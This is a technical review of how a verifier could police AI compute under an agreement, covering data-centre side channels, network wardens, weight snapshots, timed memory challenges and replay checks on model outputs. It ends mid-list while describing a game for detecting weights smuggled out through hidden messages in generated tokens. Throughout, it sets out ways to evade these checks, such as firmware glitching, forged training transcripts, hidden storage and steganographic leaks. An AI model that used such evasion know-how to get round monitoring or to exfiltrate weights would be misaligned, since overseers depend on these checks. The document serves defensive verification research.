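Information can also leave a building without using the monitored cables. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the possible routes in a three-week project. Its *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes accepting a leak of a few thousand bits per second, because blocking every leak would be far more expensive. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters out of the building would take more than three years, though smaller results could still get out.

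| Route | Rates shown or estimated, in bits per second | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100,000 through a concrete wall, using ordinary memory chips | Metal enclosure, jamming, radio receivers |
| Sound in air | 180,000 over 6 metres | Metal panels, noise, microphones |
| Sound in solids | 17 million through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Power lines | Millions with a hidden modem; 1,000 with software alone | Filters and added noise |
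| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands (estimate) | A break where the water falls through air in an earthed tank |
| Hidden optical fibre | Millions (estimate) | Inspection, regenerating light at the boundary |

Most of the demonstrated rates come from specialised equipment in favourable conditions, so they show what a defence has to withstand rather than what a typical server leaks. Inspectors can also search for this equipment. An ultrasonic transmitter, for instance, has no legitimate use in an AI server and has to be exposed to the air to work well.

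MIRI bases its defences on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which limits how fast any signal can carry information through noise:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

Here *C* is the maximum rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the available frequency range, and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The verifier can therefore lower *C* by weakening the signal or adding noise.

Power lines show why it may need to do both. A commercial filter blocks high frequencies but has to let the power itself through, which can leave about 10,000 hertz open. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the limit is

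10,000 × log₂(101) ≈ 67,000 bits per second.

A group of eight server racks has about 64 power cables, which together could carry over 4 million bits per second. If the verifier adds noise about 290 times as strong as the signal, the limit falls to 50 bits per second per cable, or 3,200 in total. MIRI expects added noise to limit each cable to tens of bits per second, but has not yet shown this with hardware.

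Noise could also hide a forbidden signal from the verifier's sensors. Since the verifier generates the noise, its sensors can subtract that noise and examine what remains. MIRI cites an experiment with ordinary radios that reduced such noise about 8,000-fold. The verifier could also switch the noise off at unpredictable moments and check for signals. The company would want to check the jammer, because the verifier would control a transmitter inside the company's building.

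MIRI estimates that parts for these defences would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. The range is wide because manufacturers now make the best power filters mostly by hand and to order. Like the estimates for taps, this one excludes the cost of guards and inspections. Taking apart 10 racks to look for hidden equipment would put about $40 million of hardware out of use, at least temporarily.

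A leak of a few thousand bits per second is tolerable only if it benefits the company. If the verifier received secrets at 1,000 bits per second, it could obtain a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. The hash processor reads unencrypted traffic, so the company needs a much stricter limit on what it can send. This limit is easier to enforce because the processor's only outgoing link passes through the company's retiming stage, and any other signal would have to escape from a building the company controls.

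### What has been built

Cankaya and colleagues trace the idea of an active warden to a 1984 paper on how prisoners might hide messages from a warden, and researchers had built software versions by 2003. The most advanced active warden that Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch, which Xing, Kang and Chen describe in *NetWarden* (2020).

The switch rewrites headers at 99.98 Gb per second on a 100 Gb port, almost the full speed of the link. It adds no more than about 100 nanoseconds of delay and can track 200,000 connections. In the tests, an attacker controlled a server and tried to send out a secret key. NetWarden closed several header channels and reduced another from 16 bits per packet to 2. It also reduced a receiver's accuracy in decoding strong timing signals from almost perfect to no better than guessing.

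Delaying packets was much slower than rewriting headers. The switch could not delay packets alone, so it passed suspicious traffic to a server, which began to lose packets above 4.5 Gb per second. Cankaya and colleagues write that others have tested retiming devices at over 100 Gb per second. But the Secure Gateway Device would have to retime all its traffic, and NetWarden's results do not show that this is possible.

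Xing and colleagues used statistics to select suspicious traffic because delaying everything would slow honest users. Two later papers suggest that such selection would be risky against a government. Li and Song (2026) found in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts* that existing detectors do not work reliably across different kinds of traffic. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025) note in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels* that each countermeasure is closely tied to one hiding method, which makes general defences hard to design. The Secure Gateway Device avoids the risk of selection by treating every packet as suspicious, which is practical at the data centre's edge because a short delay hardly matters there.

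NetWarden is also designed for a switch that everyone trusts. Nobody has yet built a warden that two opposing sides can check, or one with its functions fixed in the circuits of an FPGA, which Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require. The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a specification and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,500 of what a single 100 Gb/s link carries. Faster equipment for many of the separate tasks is already on sale, so speed may not be the main obstacle. It is less certain that the parts will work together and withstand attack.

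Cankaya and colleagues suggest a small first test with one server that answers requests, one gateway built from FPGAs, and one server that checks the results. They expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time. A red team, a group hired to attack the system, could try to get data past the gateway while others measured how much got through. This would directly test the estimates for timing and packet order. The defences against radio, sound and power-line signals need a separate trial on real racks, with their normal airflow, cooling and cabling.

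### Guards, installation and disagreements

The design depends on physical control of the building. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cables to the taps, everyone who enters, and the equipment they touch. Inspectors would check the splitters, sensors and seals at random. To make the inspectors harder to bribe or coerce, the company could insist that each team include people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

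MIRI suggests setting some of the verifier's electronics in clear resin mixed with reflective particles. Inspectors would record the particles' pattern and could later check whether anyone had disturbed it. This would reveal tampering after manufacture, but not whether the device was compromised when it arrived.

Cankaya lists installing the taps and supplying them with power as unsolved problems. Whoever installs a device could alter it, and hidden signals could also travel through its power cable. A full design would also have to protect the equipment during manufacture, transport and repair.

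The two sides also need to agree on what happens when their devices produce different hashes. A mismatch means that a component failed, someone tampered with the system, or one device misread the light. The isolated facility could help settle the matter by rehashing the company's stored copy of the traffic.

The device that found the mismatch has to report it before anyone can investigate. The company could block the alarm if it controls the device's only outgoing channel, but giving the verifier's device a private line would let it send out secrets. The verifier could at least infer from missing hashes that something was wrong, but not what. Cankaya has not found an alarm channel that would be secure enough for use between rival states.

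A device can leak information by failing on purpose. Cankaya counts one bit for each deliberate fault, and proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults they will accept before they investigate. One bit may be too low, because if the device could choose which of a million hashes to spoil, its choice would convey about 20 bits. The two sides would have to set the limit low enough to protect the company's secrets, but high enough that ordinary hardware failures do not keep setting off investigations.

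## Memory snapshots and timed memory challenges

Training that stays inside one rack can go undetected by both network taps and gateways, but it leaves traces in the accelerators' memory because the model's weights have to be stored there while the chips use them.

A verifier can use memory in three ways. It can take a snapshot of the contents and later ask the company to account for them. It can test whether data the company claims to hold, such as the approved model's weights, is in the machine's memory. Or it can fill the memory with its own data and check that no room remains for anything else. The verifier needs a trustworthy component that can read the memory to take a snapshot. It can do the other two checks from outside by sending the machine challenges and timing the responses.

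### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit's design is the first detailed proposal for recording memory. At random moments, the accelerator's firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the shard of weights in its HBM to the company's storage, and hashes the copy. The timing has to be random because a company that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a snapshot. The firmware either keeps the hash in a part of the chip that only firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, in which case the chip waits for the server's acknowledgement before it resumes work.

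A shard is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and the verifier cannot tell from the shard alone which model it belongs to. But it works well as a fingerprint of the training run that produced it. Even with every weight rounded to a single bit, there are far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards, and the one that training produces depends almost entirely on the starting weights, the settings, and the data in the order the model received them. Shavit therefore requires the company to keep a training transcript containing the settings, the ordered data and a series of checkpoints. The company gives the verifier hashes of the transcript and must later show that this training leads to the snapshot.

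Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the run itself, so the inspector repeats only parts of it. Suppose a run took 100,000 steps and the company saved a checkpoint every 1,000. The inspector loads the checkpoint from step 42,000 onto computers that both sides trust, feeds in the next 1,000 batches of data, and compares the result with the company's checkpoint from step 43,000. This takes 1% of the original computation. Small differences in the hardware's arithmetic prevent an exact match, so the inspector accepts any result within an agreed distance of the company's checkpoint.

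This method comes from proof of learning, a technique for showing who trained a model. Researchers have found ways to fool the original version, and a company under inspection is a harder opponent than the one that version was designed for. The company knows the true transcript, and it may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training run cost. Some forgeries need hardly any computation. The company could claim that the snapshot shows a model's random starting weights, or it could present one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended.

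Shavit would stop both tricks by making companies generate all starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known method, which the inspector can repeat. The company could also commit to its settings and data before training, when nobody can predict what a later snapshot will contain. Committing to data in advance does not work for online reinforcement learning, where the training data come from the model's own attempts at a task. The inspector still has an advantage, because the company must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the inspector will apply. Shavit suggests keeping some of the tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, but leaves designing a provably secure method as an open problem.

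### Working through the inspection figures

The snapshots are useful only if inspectors reach a chip that saved an incriminating one. An inspector confirms the chip's serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The 771 inspections a year mentioned earlier, for a company with 100,000 chips, follow from a short calculation:

1. The run needs 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At an H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, this would occupy about 314 chips for a year, or 0.314% of the company's stock.
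2. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that a participating chip saved at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%.
3. One random inspection therefore finds evidence with probability 0.00314 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00298.
4. A 90% chance of finding evidence at least once takes ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771 inspections, or about 63 a month.

The calculation counts only snapshots taken after the run exceeded the legal limit, because the company could have stopped before then without breaking any rule. As a result, the 90% figure applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit.

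A government could also spread one forbidden run over many companies, so that each contributed only a few chips. Inspectors would then have to treat the world's chips as a single stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections grows with the world's total computing power, so the 100 million H100 equivalents projected for 2027 would require about 770 inspectors under the same limit.

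### Where the scheme relies on the suspect chip

All these figures assume that the firmware chooses unpredictable moments, copies the right part of memory, hashes the copy and protects the hash. A company that could replace the firmware could record snapshots of a harmless model while it trained another one. Shavit therefore relies on secure boot, and wants chips to refuse older firmware that lacks the logging function. Shavit also wants the chips to report remotely when they received the update, which would reveal whether a company had installed the logging firmware only the day before an inspection.

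Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Part II* of the FlexHEG proposal that the most common way to defeat secure boot is to load unauthorised firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. Inspectors are more likely to notice an attack that cuts into the package than a voltage glitch, which may leave the chip intact. A chipmaker helping the company cheat could also sign firmware with a hidden way to switch off logging, and inspectors might find nothing wrong with the hardware.

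Even firmware that has not been tampered with would have trouble identifying what to record, because different programs keep their weights in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests recording the part that the company says holds the weights, together with a copy of the program, so that an inspector can check the claim later. The chips also do work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for the firmware to identify such work. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and a company could use them for the forbidden run.

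### A chiplet under the memory

The snapshots would be more trustworthy if a different component took them. *Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025), a workshop paper, proposes a "guarantee chiplet", a small chip with an open-source design that manufacturers would place underneath the HBM stack. The chiplet is related to the guarantee processor described earlier. From beneath the stack, it could directly observe traffic between the memory and the accelerator's processor, without relying on the accelerator processor's firmware or circuits.

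The chiplet could sign snapshots of the memory and records of the instructions that the accelerator used. It could also check random parts of the declared work. For example, it could record the row and column that the processor read to compute one entry of a matrix product, recompute that entry, and compare the result with the number the processor wrote back. This check could expose the faulty multiplier that attestation missed in the earlier example.

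Some data would never reach the chiplet, because processors keep small amounts in their own caches and registers. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) gives hardware figures for Nvidia's A100 that add up to about 88 MB of such storage, compared with 40 GB of HBM. A large language model does not fit in 88 MB, so the chiplet could observe most of the work that matters to a verifier.

The verifier would no longer have to trust the main processor, but it would have to trust the chiplet, the factory that made it, the company that assembled the package, and the protection of the signing key. Petrie expects tampering to be difficult because the chiplet sits under the memory, and expects a single design to suit several leading accelerators because they share the HBM standard. The chiplet is still only a proposal, and the earlier doubts about proving what a foundry has made apply to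 it too.

The chiplet cannot be added to accelerators already in service. The earlier estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in guarantee processors is a rough guide to how long it would take to arrive. The retrofit that reads HBM through a spare server slot could come sooner, because Nvidia already lets other manufacturers' devices access that memory directly. However, Petrie and Aarne note that confidential mode currently blocks this access.

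### Timing an answer

A timed memory challenge requires no trusted component inside the server. The verifier asks for something that the server can return quickly only if it has the data at hand. The procedure that Cankaya outlines would work roughly like this:

1. The company declares what a server's memory holds, for example the weights of the approved model, and commits to those data with a hash.
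2. A probe near the server, which the verifier controls, sends a list of random positions and starts a clock.
3. The server reads the values at those positions and sends them back.
4. The probe stops the clock. A network tap hashes the question and the answer along with the rest of the traffic.
5. The isolated facility later compares the answer with the declared weights. An answer that is correct but late suggests that the data were somewhere else.

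A server reads its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds (ns). Reading another server's memory over the network takes 1,000 to 2,000 ns, even with the fastest common method, remote direct memory access (RDMA), which doesn't involve the other server's processor. Reading from one of the fastest solid-state drives takes about 3,000 ns. Each response time also includes the round trip between the probe and the server, which the verifier can measure beforehand.

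The variation in this extra time between answers has to be small compared with the gap. Cankaya estimates the variation at tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds if the server's software bypasses the operating system's usual network functions. The delay from fetching data over the network would then be about ten times the variation. The timing varies much more with ordinary network software.

Repeating the challenge helps only if a large share of the data is elsewhere. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 µs and fetching remote data adds 1 µs. Averaging 10,000 answers reduces the uncertainty to 0.05 µs, so the delay would be easy to detect if every answer came from another server. But if only 1% of the data were elsewhere, the average would rise by 0.01 µs, and it would take more than 2 million answers to detect this reliably. A steady connection therefore matters more than a fast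 one. Earlier researchers who used timing to find malicious software on phones preferred to put the checking program on the SIM card, whose link is slow but very regular.

Cankaya calls a group of memory locations a response-time domain if the probe cannot distinguish their delays. Accelerators in one rack can read one another's memory so quickly that the whole rack may form one domain. The verifier would then learn that the approved model is in the rack, but not which chip holds it.

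A correct and prompt answer also does not rule out other data in memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, so a server with eight 80 GB accelerators could answer every question about it and still have 500 GB of HBM free for another model.

### Filling the memory of a pod

The verifier can rule out a second model by filling all the memory with random data and then testing random positions. If the server kept any other data, it must have discarded some of the random data to make room. A successful test also means that the random data has overwritten the memory's earlier contents, so Cankaya calls the procedure memory wiping.

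Take a pod of 32 servers with 256 accelerators, the size used earlier to estimate network traffic. Assume that each accelerator has 80 GB of HBM and each server another 2 TB of ordinary memory. The capacity is

256 × 80 GB + 32 × 2 TB ≈ 84.5 TB.

If the verifier sends the filler over one 400 Gb/s link (50 GB/s), filling the memory takes about 28 minutes. If each server also has 30 TB of solid-state drives, filling those takes another 5.3 hours, provided the drives keep up with the link. These capacities are assumptions, but the results are consistent with Cankaya's estimates of tens of minutes for a pod's memory and hours for its drives.

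Now suppose that the company tries to keep a hidden model with 70 billion weights in memory. It has to discard 140 GB of filler, or about 0.17% of the total. Each random challenge then has a 0.17% chance of hitting a missing part, and the sampling formula gives the chance of finding at least one:

| Data hidden in 84.5 TB of memory | 1,800 challenges | 10,000 challenges | 1,000,000 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
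| 140 GB (70 billion weights) | 95% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 14 GB (7 billion weights) | 26% | 81% | over 99.99% |
| 1 GB | 2% | 11% | over 99.99% |

Even if each challenge took 10 µs and the probe sent them one at a time, a million would take ten seconds. Filling the memory takes longer, so the verifier can send enough challenges to find very small hidden files.

The filler must be impossible for the servers to compress or recompute, or they could store less of it and use the space they saved. To prevent recomputation, the verifier could generate the filler from a secret key that never enters the pod. The probe could then work out the correct value for any position without storing 84.5 TB, while the servers would have to keep all the data. Cankaya also considers letting the servers generate the filler by repeated hashing, which avoids sending it over the network. But the servers could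 then recompute it, so each value would have to take longer to compute than to read from memory, which is hard to ensure on machines built to calculate quickly.

### Experiments on one accelerator and one small computer

SAGE, built by Ivanov and colleagues, comes closest to a timed challenge for a data-centre accelerator. It tests whether an A100 is running the right program. A small trusted program in an Intel SGX enclave (an older type of TEE) on the server's CPU sends the GPU an unpredictable challenge. The GPU then runs a function that reads its own code at pseudo-random positions and combines what it reads into a checksum. The function uses all the GPU's processing units and available registers, so any additional work should slow it down. The enclave accepts the checksum only if it is correct and arrives on time.

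In the most precise test, the function used 99% of the GPU's peak capacity and took 0.4941 seconds on average over 100 runs. The team set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, which would reject about one honest run in 200. After they added a single instruction that did nothing, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. Timing on an accelerator can therefore be sensitive enough to detect a very small change in the code.

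The tested version of SAGE lacked its defence against an attacker who keeps an intact copy of the function in memory for the checksum to read while running an altered copy. The defence is meant to be code that changes itself as it runs, but adding it reduced the GPU's utilisation to 75%, leaving idle time that an attacker could use. Ivanov and colleagues restored full utilisation with a further change, but the CPU then needed 8 to 39 minutes to verify one checksum, which they considered impractical.

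SAGE also checks very little memory. The paper gives the size of the tested area as 524,288 bytes in one place and as 524,288 four-byte numbers in another. Even the larger figure is only about 2 MB of the A100's 40 GB. SAGE can therefore help show that a GPU is running the right program, but not that the rest of its memory is free of a second model.

In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, Doku and Dinda (2025) tested whether timing could expose a change as small as one word of memory. Their algorithm, MULTIPASS, reads the memory in a random order and keeps a running result. It scrambles each value it reads with fresh random numbers from the verifier, multiplies the running result by a random number *x*, adds the scrambled value, and keeps the remainder after division by a prime *p*.

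For example, let *x* be 10, *p* be 101, and the scrambled values be 3, 7 and 4. The result starts at 3, becomes 3 × 10 + 7 = 37, and then becomes 37 × 10 + 4 = 374, which leaves a remainder of 71 when divided by 101. If the second value were 8, the remainder would be 81. Each step needs the previous result, so a processor cannot save time by doing several steps at once.

Malicious software that occupies part of this memory has to store the original contents somewhere slower and fetch them on every pass to get the right result. Doku and Dinda tested this on a RockPro64, a small computer with an ARM processor. Making 500 passes over 192 KB of fast on-chip memory took 9.59 seconds, timed by a separate microcontroller. Swapping one word per pass with ordinary memory added about 4 milliseconds, and using a faster location added about 1 millisecond. The standard deviation of honest runs was only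 0.185 milliseconds, so both attacks were clearly detectable.

They report no missed attacks in 50 runs of each kind, and no false alarms with two of their three statistical tests. The lack of false alarms is odd, because one of those two tests is designed to flag the most extreme 5% of honest runs. A single pass over the computer's full 4 GB of memory took about 28 minutes. Sending filler to the entire pod in the earlier example would take the same time, though the pod has about 20,000 times as much memory.

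Neither system was designed for a regulator checking a company that owns the machines. Doku and Dinda assume that the verifier physically possesses the device and that nobody has modified its hardware. Ivanov and colleagues trust the GPU's hardware and firmware, and assume that the verifier knows the clock speed. A company could run its chips faster than declared and use the time saved to hide extra work. It could also attack SAGE's enclave, which runs on the company's own CPU.

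Amodo's first memory-wiping experiments directly target AI verification, but Cankaya describes them as early work in progress. Cankaya also lists a project called computational accounting, which was still unpublished when the system overview appeared. It fills a machine's memory and caches with data from an outside auditor, then tests random positions against a deadline.

### Getting the answer from somewhere else

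With SAGE, a second GPU could compute the checksum and pass it to the GPU under test. Ivanov and colleagues would prevent this by setting a time limit too tight for messaging a remote machine. But the limit in their test was 2.3 milliseconds above the average time, over a thousand times the 1 to 2 µs that a fast network needs to reach another server, so an intact A100 in the next rack could have answered in time.

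Memory wiping has the same problem. If the verifier fills one server while a neighbouring server has free memory, the company can store the missing filler there. To prevent this, the verifier could fill the whole response-time domain at once or unplug the pod's other network links during the test. Unplugging the links is slower and needs inspectors on site, but it makes the result much less dependent on precise timing. If every part of the pod is full and the servers cannot recompute the filler, the company has nowhere to keep the missing data.

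This holds only if the verifier knows the pod's full capacity. Solid-state drives keep some spare storage that the drive's firmware controls and the server cannot address. If the drives in the example reserved 7%, the pod would have about 67 TB of hidden space, enough for more than 400 copies of the 140 GB model. Cankaya lists such leftover capacity as an open question. Inspectors could remove the drives before the test or allow only drives they have examined, but either would disrupt the company's work further.

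Recomputation is also a concern when the verifier tests for declared data instead of filler. A server can rebuild a KV cache from the text the model has processed, but this means running the model again, which takes far longer than the microseconds a challenge allows. Compressed weights are harder to rule out, because a server might be able to unpack a small piece in time. A verifier who wants to be sure that no space is free should therefore use random filler.

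**Downtime.** A pod of this size earns about $67,000 a day by the earlier estimate, so a 28-minute memory wipe would cost about $1,300 in lost revenue, and 5.3 hours for the drives would cost about $15,000. Wiping only the memory each week would take up 0.3% of the pod's time, and wiping the drives as well would raise this to more than 3%. The company would also have to stop its jobs, save their state elsewhere and load it again afterwards. A network tap should record what the company loads, since it could otherwise reload a hidden model.

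Challenges during normal operation would avoid most of this downtime, but they depend on precise timing. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe, at any point in a network, can distinguish data in one server's memory from data in another's. The figures for memory and network delays come from separate measurements of components, so someone still has to measure the full response time at the server's own link, behind one or more switches, and inside the server. The challenges would also have to work with many types of data without interrupting the company's jobs.

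Cankaya expects that one probe per group of tightly connected accelerators would cost far less than the hardware it monitors, but thinks one per server could be expensive. In this design, memory challenges are therefore an optional addition to network taps.

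## Recomputing declared work

Network taps and memory checks give the verifier records that the company cannot alter afterwards. The verifier still has to replay the work to find out whether a record is true, for example whether the approved model wrote the recorded answer to a user's request.

Replay can take less computing time than the original work. The company's servers had to generate the tokens one at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer. It can run the request and answer through the model in a single pass, called prefill, and get the model's predictions at every position. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) write in *DiFR* that prefill often processes 3 to 5 times as many tokens per second as generation. Each prediction is based on the recorded text, so one differing token does not invalidate the rest of the comparison.

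### What a replay has to reproduce

At each position, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Most inference software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A random-number generator produces the noise from a starting number, the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can produce the same noise. To repeat an answer exactly, the verifier needs the following:

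| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Complete input, including hidden instructions and earlier messages | It determines what the model responds to |
| Exact weights, in the number format the company used | Storing weights with fewer bits changes the scores |
| Sampling settings and seed | They determine the noise |
| Software versions and any custom kernels | They set the order of most additions |
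| Accelerator type | Its circuits fix the order of the remaining additions and approximate some functions |
| Division of work across chips | It determines which partial sums the chips combine |
| Batch size, the number of requests in each forward pass | It can make the software choose a different kernel |

The last four rows matter because accelerators round their results, and the order of the additions affects what they round away. Many models use a number format called BF16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can hold only even numbers, and it rounds 257 to 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore gives two different answers:

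(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Accelerators usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so the differences are much smaller in practice. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, even a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers.

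### Exact replay

Cankaya argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of this variation is not random. A busy server handles more requests in each pass, which changes the size of the matrices it multiplies. The software may then pick a kernel that adds in a different order. Under the same conditions, the order stays the same unless the kernel uses atomic additions, in which many threads add to one total in whatever order they finish.

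Cankaya tested this on rented Nvidia GPUs with unmodified versions of two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in formats from 16 bits down to 4. With all the conditions fixed, repeated runs almost always matched in every bit. Results also matched across different cards of the same type, and between the H100 and H200, which share a chip design. Some models with integer weights were exceptions, and Cankaya traced their mismatches to atomic additions in the kernels that unpack those weights. Qwen 3 8B, for example, gave repeatable results with one unpacking kernel but not with another.

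The number of other requests in the batch often changed the result, but their contents never did. Exact replay could therefore expose a company that added an undeclared request to a declared batch. It would not always work, because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results. With more than about 4,000 tokens of text, batch size stopped affecting prefill.

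A company could also install kernels that give the same result at every batch size. It would then not have to record the batch size, but the verifier would lose this evidence of hidden requests. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to check.

**Replaying on another chip.** The verifier may not have the company's type of accelerator, or may not trust it. Cankaya measured the effect of using a different type, mostly by replaying A100 results on an H100. The table compares the deviation caused by a false declaration with the deviation caused by the change of chip alone. A ratio near 1 means the verifier cannot tell the two apart.

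| What the company misstates | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in token-by-token generation |
|---|---|---|
| Method of storing 4-bit weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Software for the attention layers | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of chips sharing the work | 0.90 | not tested |

Ordinary replay on a different chip can thus expose a large change to the model or software, but not a hidden request. Cankaya also replayed generated text in a single prefill pass on the same type of chip, and again could not detect the batch size. To detect it, a verifier has to repeat the token-by-token steps and give up the efficiency of prefill.

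To avoid needing the same hardware, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU. It reproduces the order of additions inside the chip and the choices Nvidia's software makes. It also looks up the results of the chip's approximate functions in tables. One table is 4 GB because it holds the result for every possible 32-bit input.

In tests with Qwen3-4B, the emulator matched every value in the feed-forward layers on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when the GPU used an open-source kernel library. It also matched 71 million values from an attention layer on the A100, and a full pass through all 36 blocks. With Nvidia's own library, it failed to match only on the H100 with 100-token inputs, where the library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator does not cover. In one step, 37.9% of the values differed, typically only in the last digit or two. Running the H100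 in confidential mode did not change these results.

Emulation is slow, but the verifier only needs it for a sample. Cankaya considers a sample of 50 batches of 64 requests a day, with 6,000 tokens per request and a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server CPUs, or about 275 in a pessimistic case with ten times as many batches and much longer texts. Emulation needs at least ten times as much computing power as the arithmetic alone, so it would occupy at least about 30 CPUs in the first case and 2,750 in the pessimistic one.

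Cankaya calculates that checking these 3,200 requests gives a 96% chance of detecting a company that falsifies 0.1% of its records. This assumes that each request is an independent sample. The requests come from only 50 batches, so if the company falsified whole batches, the chance would fall to about 5%. Picking single requests from many different batches would be better, although an exact replay of each would still have to recreate the batch size.

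The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. Extending it to them looks feasible, because several such models gave repeatable results on GPUs and Cankaya found no new kinds of arithmetic in the code of one of them. Nobody has tested the emulator on chips from other manufacturers. Cankaya also did not test training, where some common kernels use atomic additions. Deterministic kernels exist, but the company would have to use them for an inspector to replay parts of a training transcript exactly.

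### Accepting small differences

Karvonen and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that companies will use varied hardware and software and that verifiers must tolerate some rounding noise. Their Token-DiFR method measures how far each recorded token fell short of winning. If ℓᵢ is the verifier's score for token *i*, *gᵢ* is the noise from the seed, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that scales the noise, the shortfall of the recorded token *t* is

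δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + *T* *gᵢ*) − (ℓₜ + *T* *gₜ*).

Suppose that *T* is 1 and that the company's chip gives "red" a score of 3.00 and "blue" 2.60. The noise adds 0.50 to "red" and 0.91 to "blue", so "blue" wins by 3.51 to 3.50. The verifier's chip gives "red" 3.02 instead, which raises its total to 3.52. The recorded token, "blue", falls 0.01 short of "red", which rounding could easily explain. A shortfall of 2 would suggest different weights, a different seed, or a token that the model did not choose.

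Token-DiFR was tested on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched between provider and verifier, so the evidence comes from averaging the shortfalls over many tokens. The measure of detection was AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, with false alarms allowed on at most 1% of honest batches. Within 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit weights from 16-bit ones with an AUC above 0.999. Storing the KV cache in 8 bits is a subtler saving and took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

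Using the seed makes the test harder to evade. A simpler test measures only how likely the recorded tokens were on average, and the team evaded it by adjusting the temperature of a degraded model. Token-DiFR still detected that model.

The weak point is the choice of tolerance. For the 30-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face's software differed from vLLM by about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did. The team judged this difference too large to count as harmless noise and left those runs out of the main baseline. Even then, when they pooled honest results from different GPUs, the standard score no longer reliably detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Other ways of combining the scores restored good performance, as did matching the verifier's hardware and software to the provider's. A company that could influence which setups count as honest could widen the tolerance and cheat within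 it.

Other methods compare the model's internal activations, which carry more information than its choice of tokens. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider takes the largest values in the last layer's output, because rounding affects them least, and encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial. The encoding uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the full activations. The verifier recomputes the activations and checks that the largest values roughly agree. In tests on three models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues counter that it misses minor changes, such as lower-precision weights, because it uses a single threshold for all models.

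Activation-DiFR multiplies the activations by a random table that both sides generate from a shared seed. This produces a much shorter list of numbers that approximately preserves the distances between activations, so the verifier can compare the short lists instead of the full activations. The method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

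| Method | Output tokens needed to detect 4-bit weights | Extra data per output token | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | One could be enough | One hash per answer | Needs a complete record of the setup |
| Token-DiFR | About 300 | None | Small changes can hide within the tolerance |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 | Under 1 byte in easy cases, up to 30 in hard ones | Does not check how the company chose the tokens |
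| TOPLOC | A few, with thresholds tuned to the model | About 8 bytes in the original design | Does not check how the company chose the tokens |

The weakness in the last two rows is serious for a regulator. A company could write any text, run it through the approved model, and submit genuine activations. These would show that the model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. Token-DiFR or exact replay can check whether the model wrote the text, provided the company records the seeds. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Token-DiFR with Activation-DiFR when a user needs the most confidence.

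### Limiting messages hidden in outputs

Any freedom to choose tokens could also carry a hidden message. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, set out to limit this for a laboratory whose servers an intruder controls. They define security through a game:

1. The attacker prepares an encoder on the server and a decoder outside it. The two can share secrets in advance.
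2. The game draws a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the model's weights, and a random seed for the answer.
3. The encoder sees both and writes an answer.
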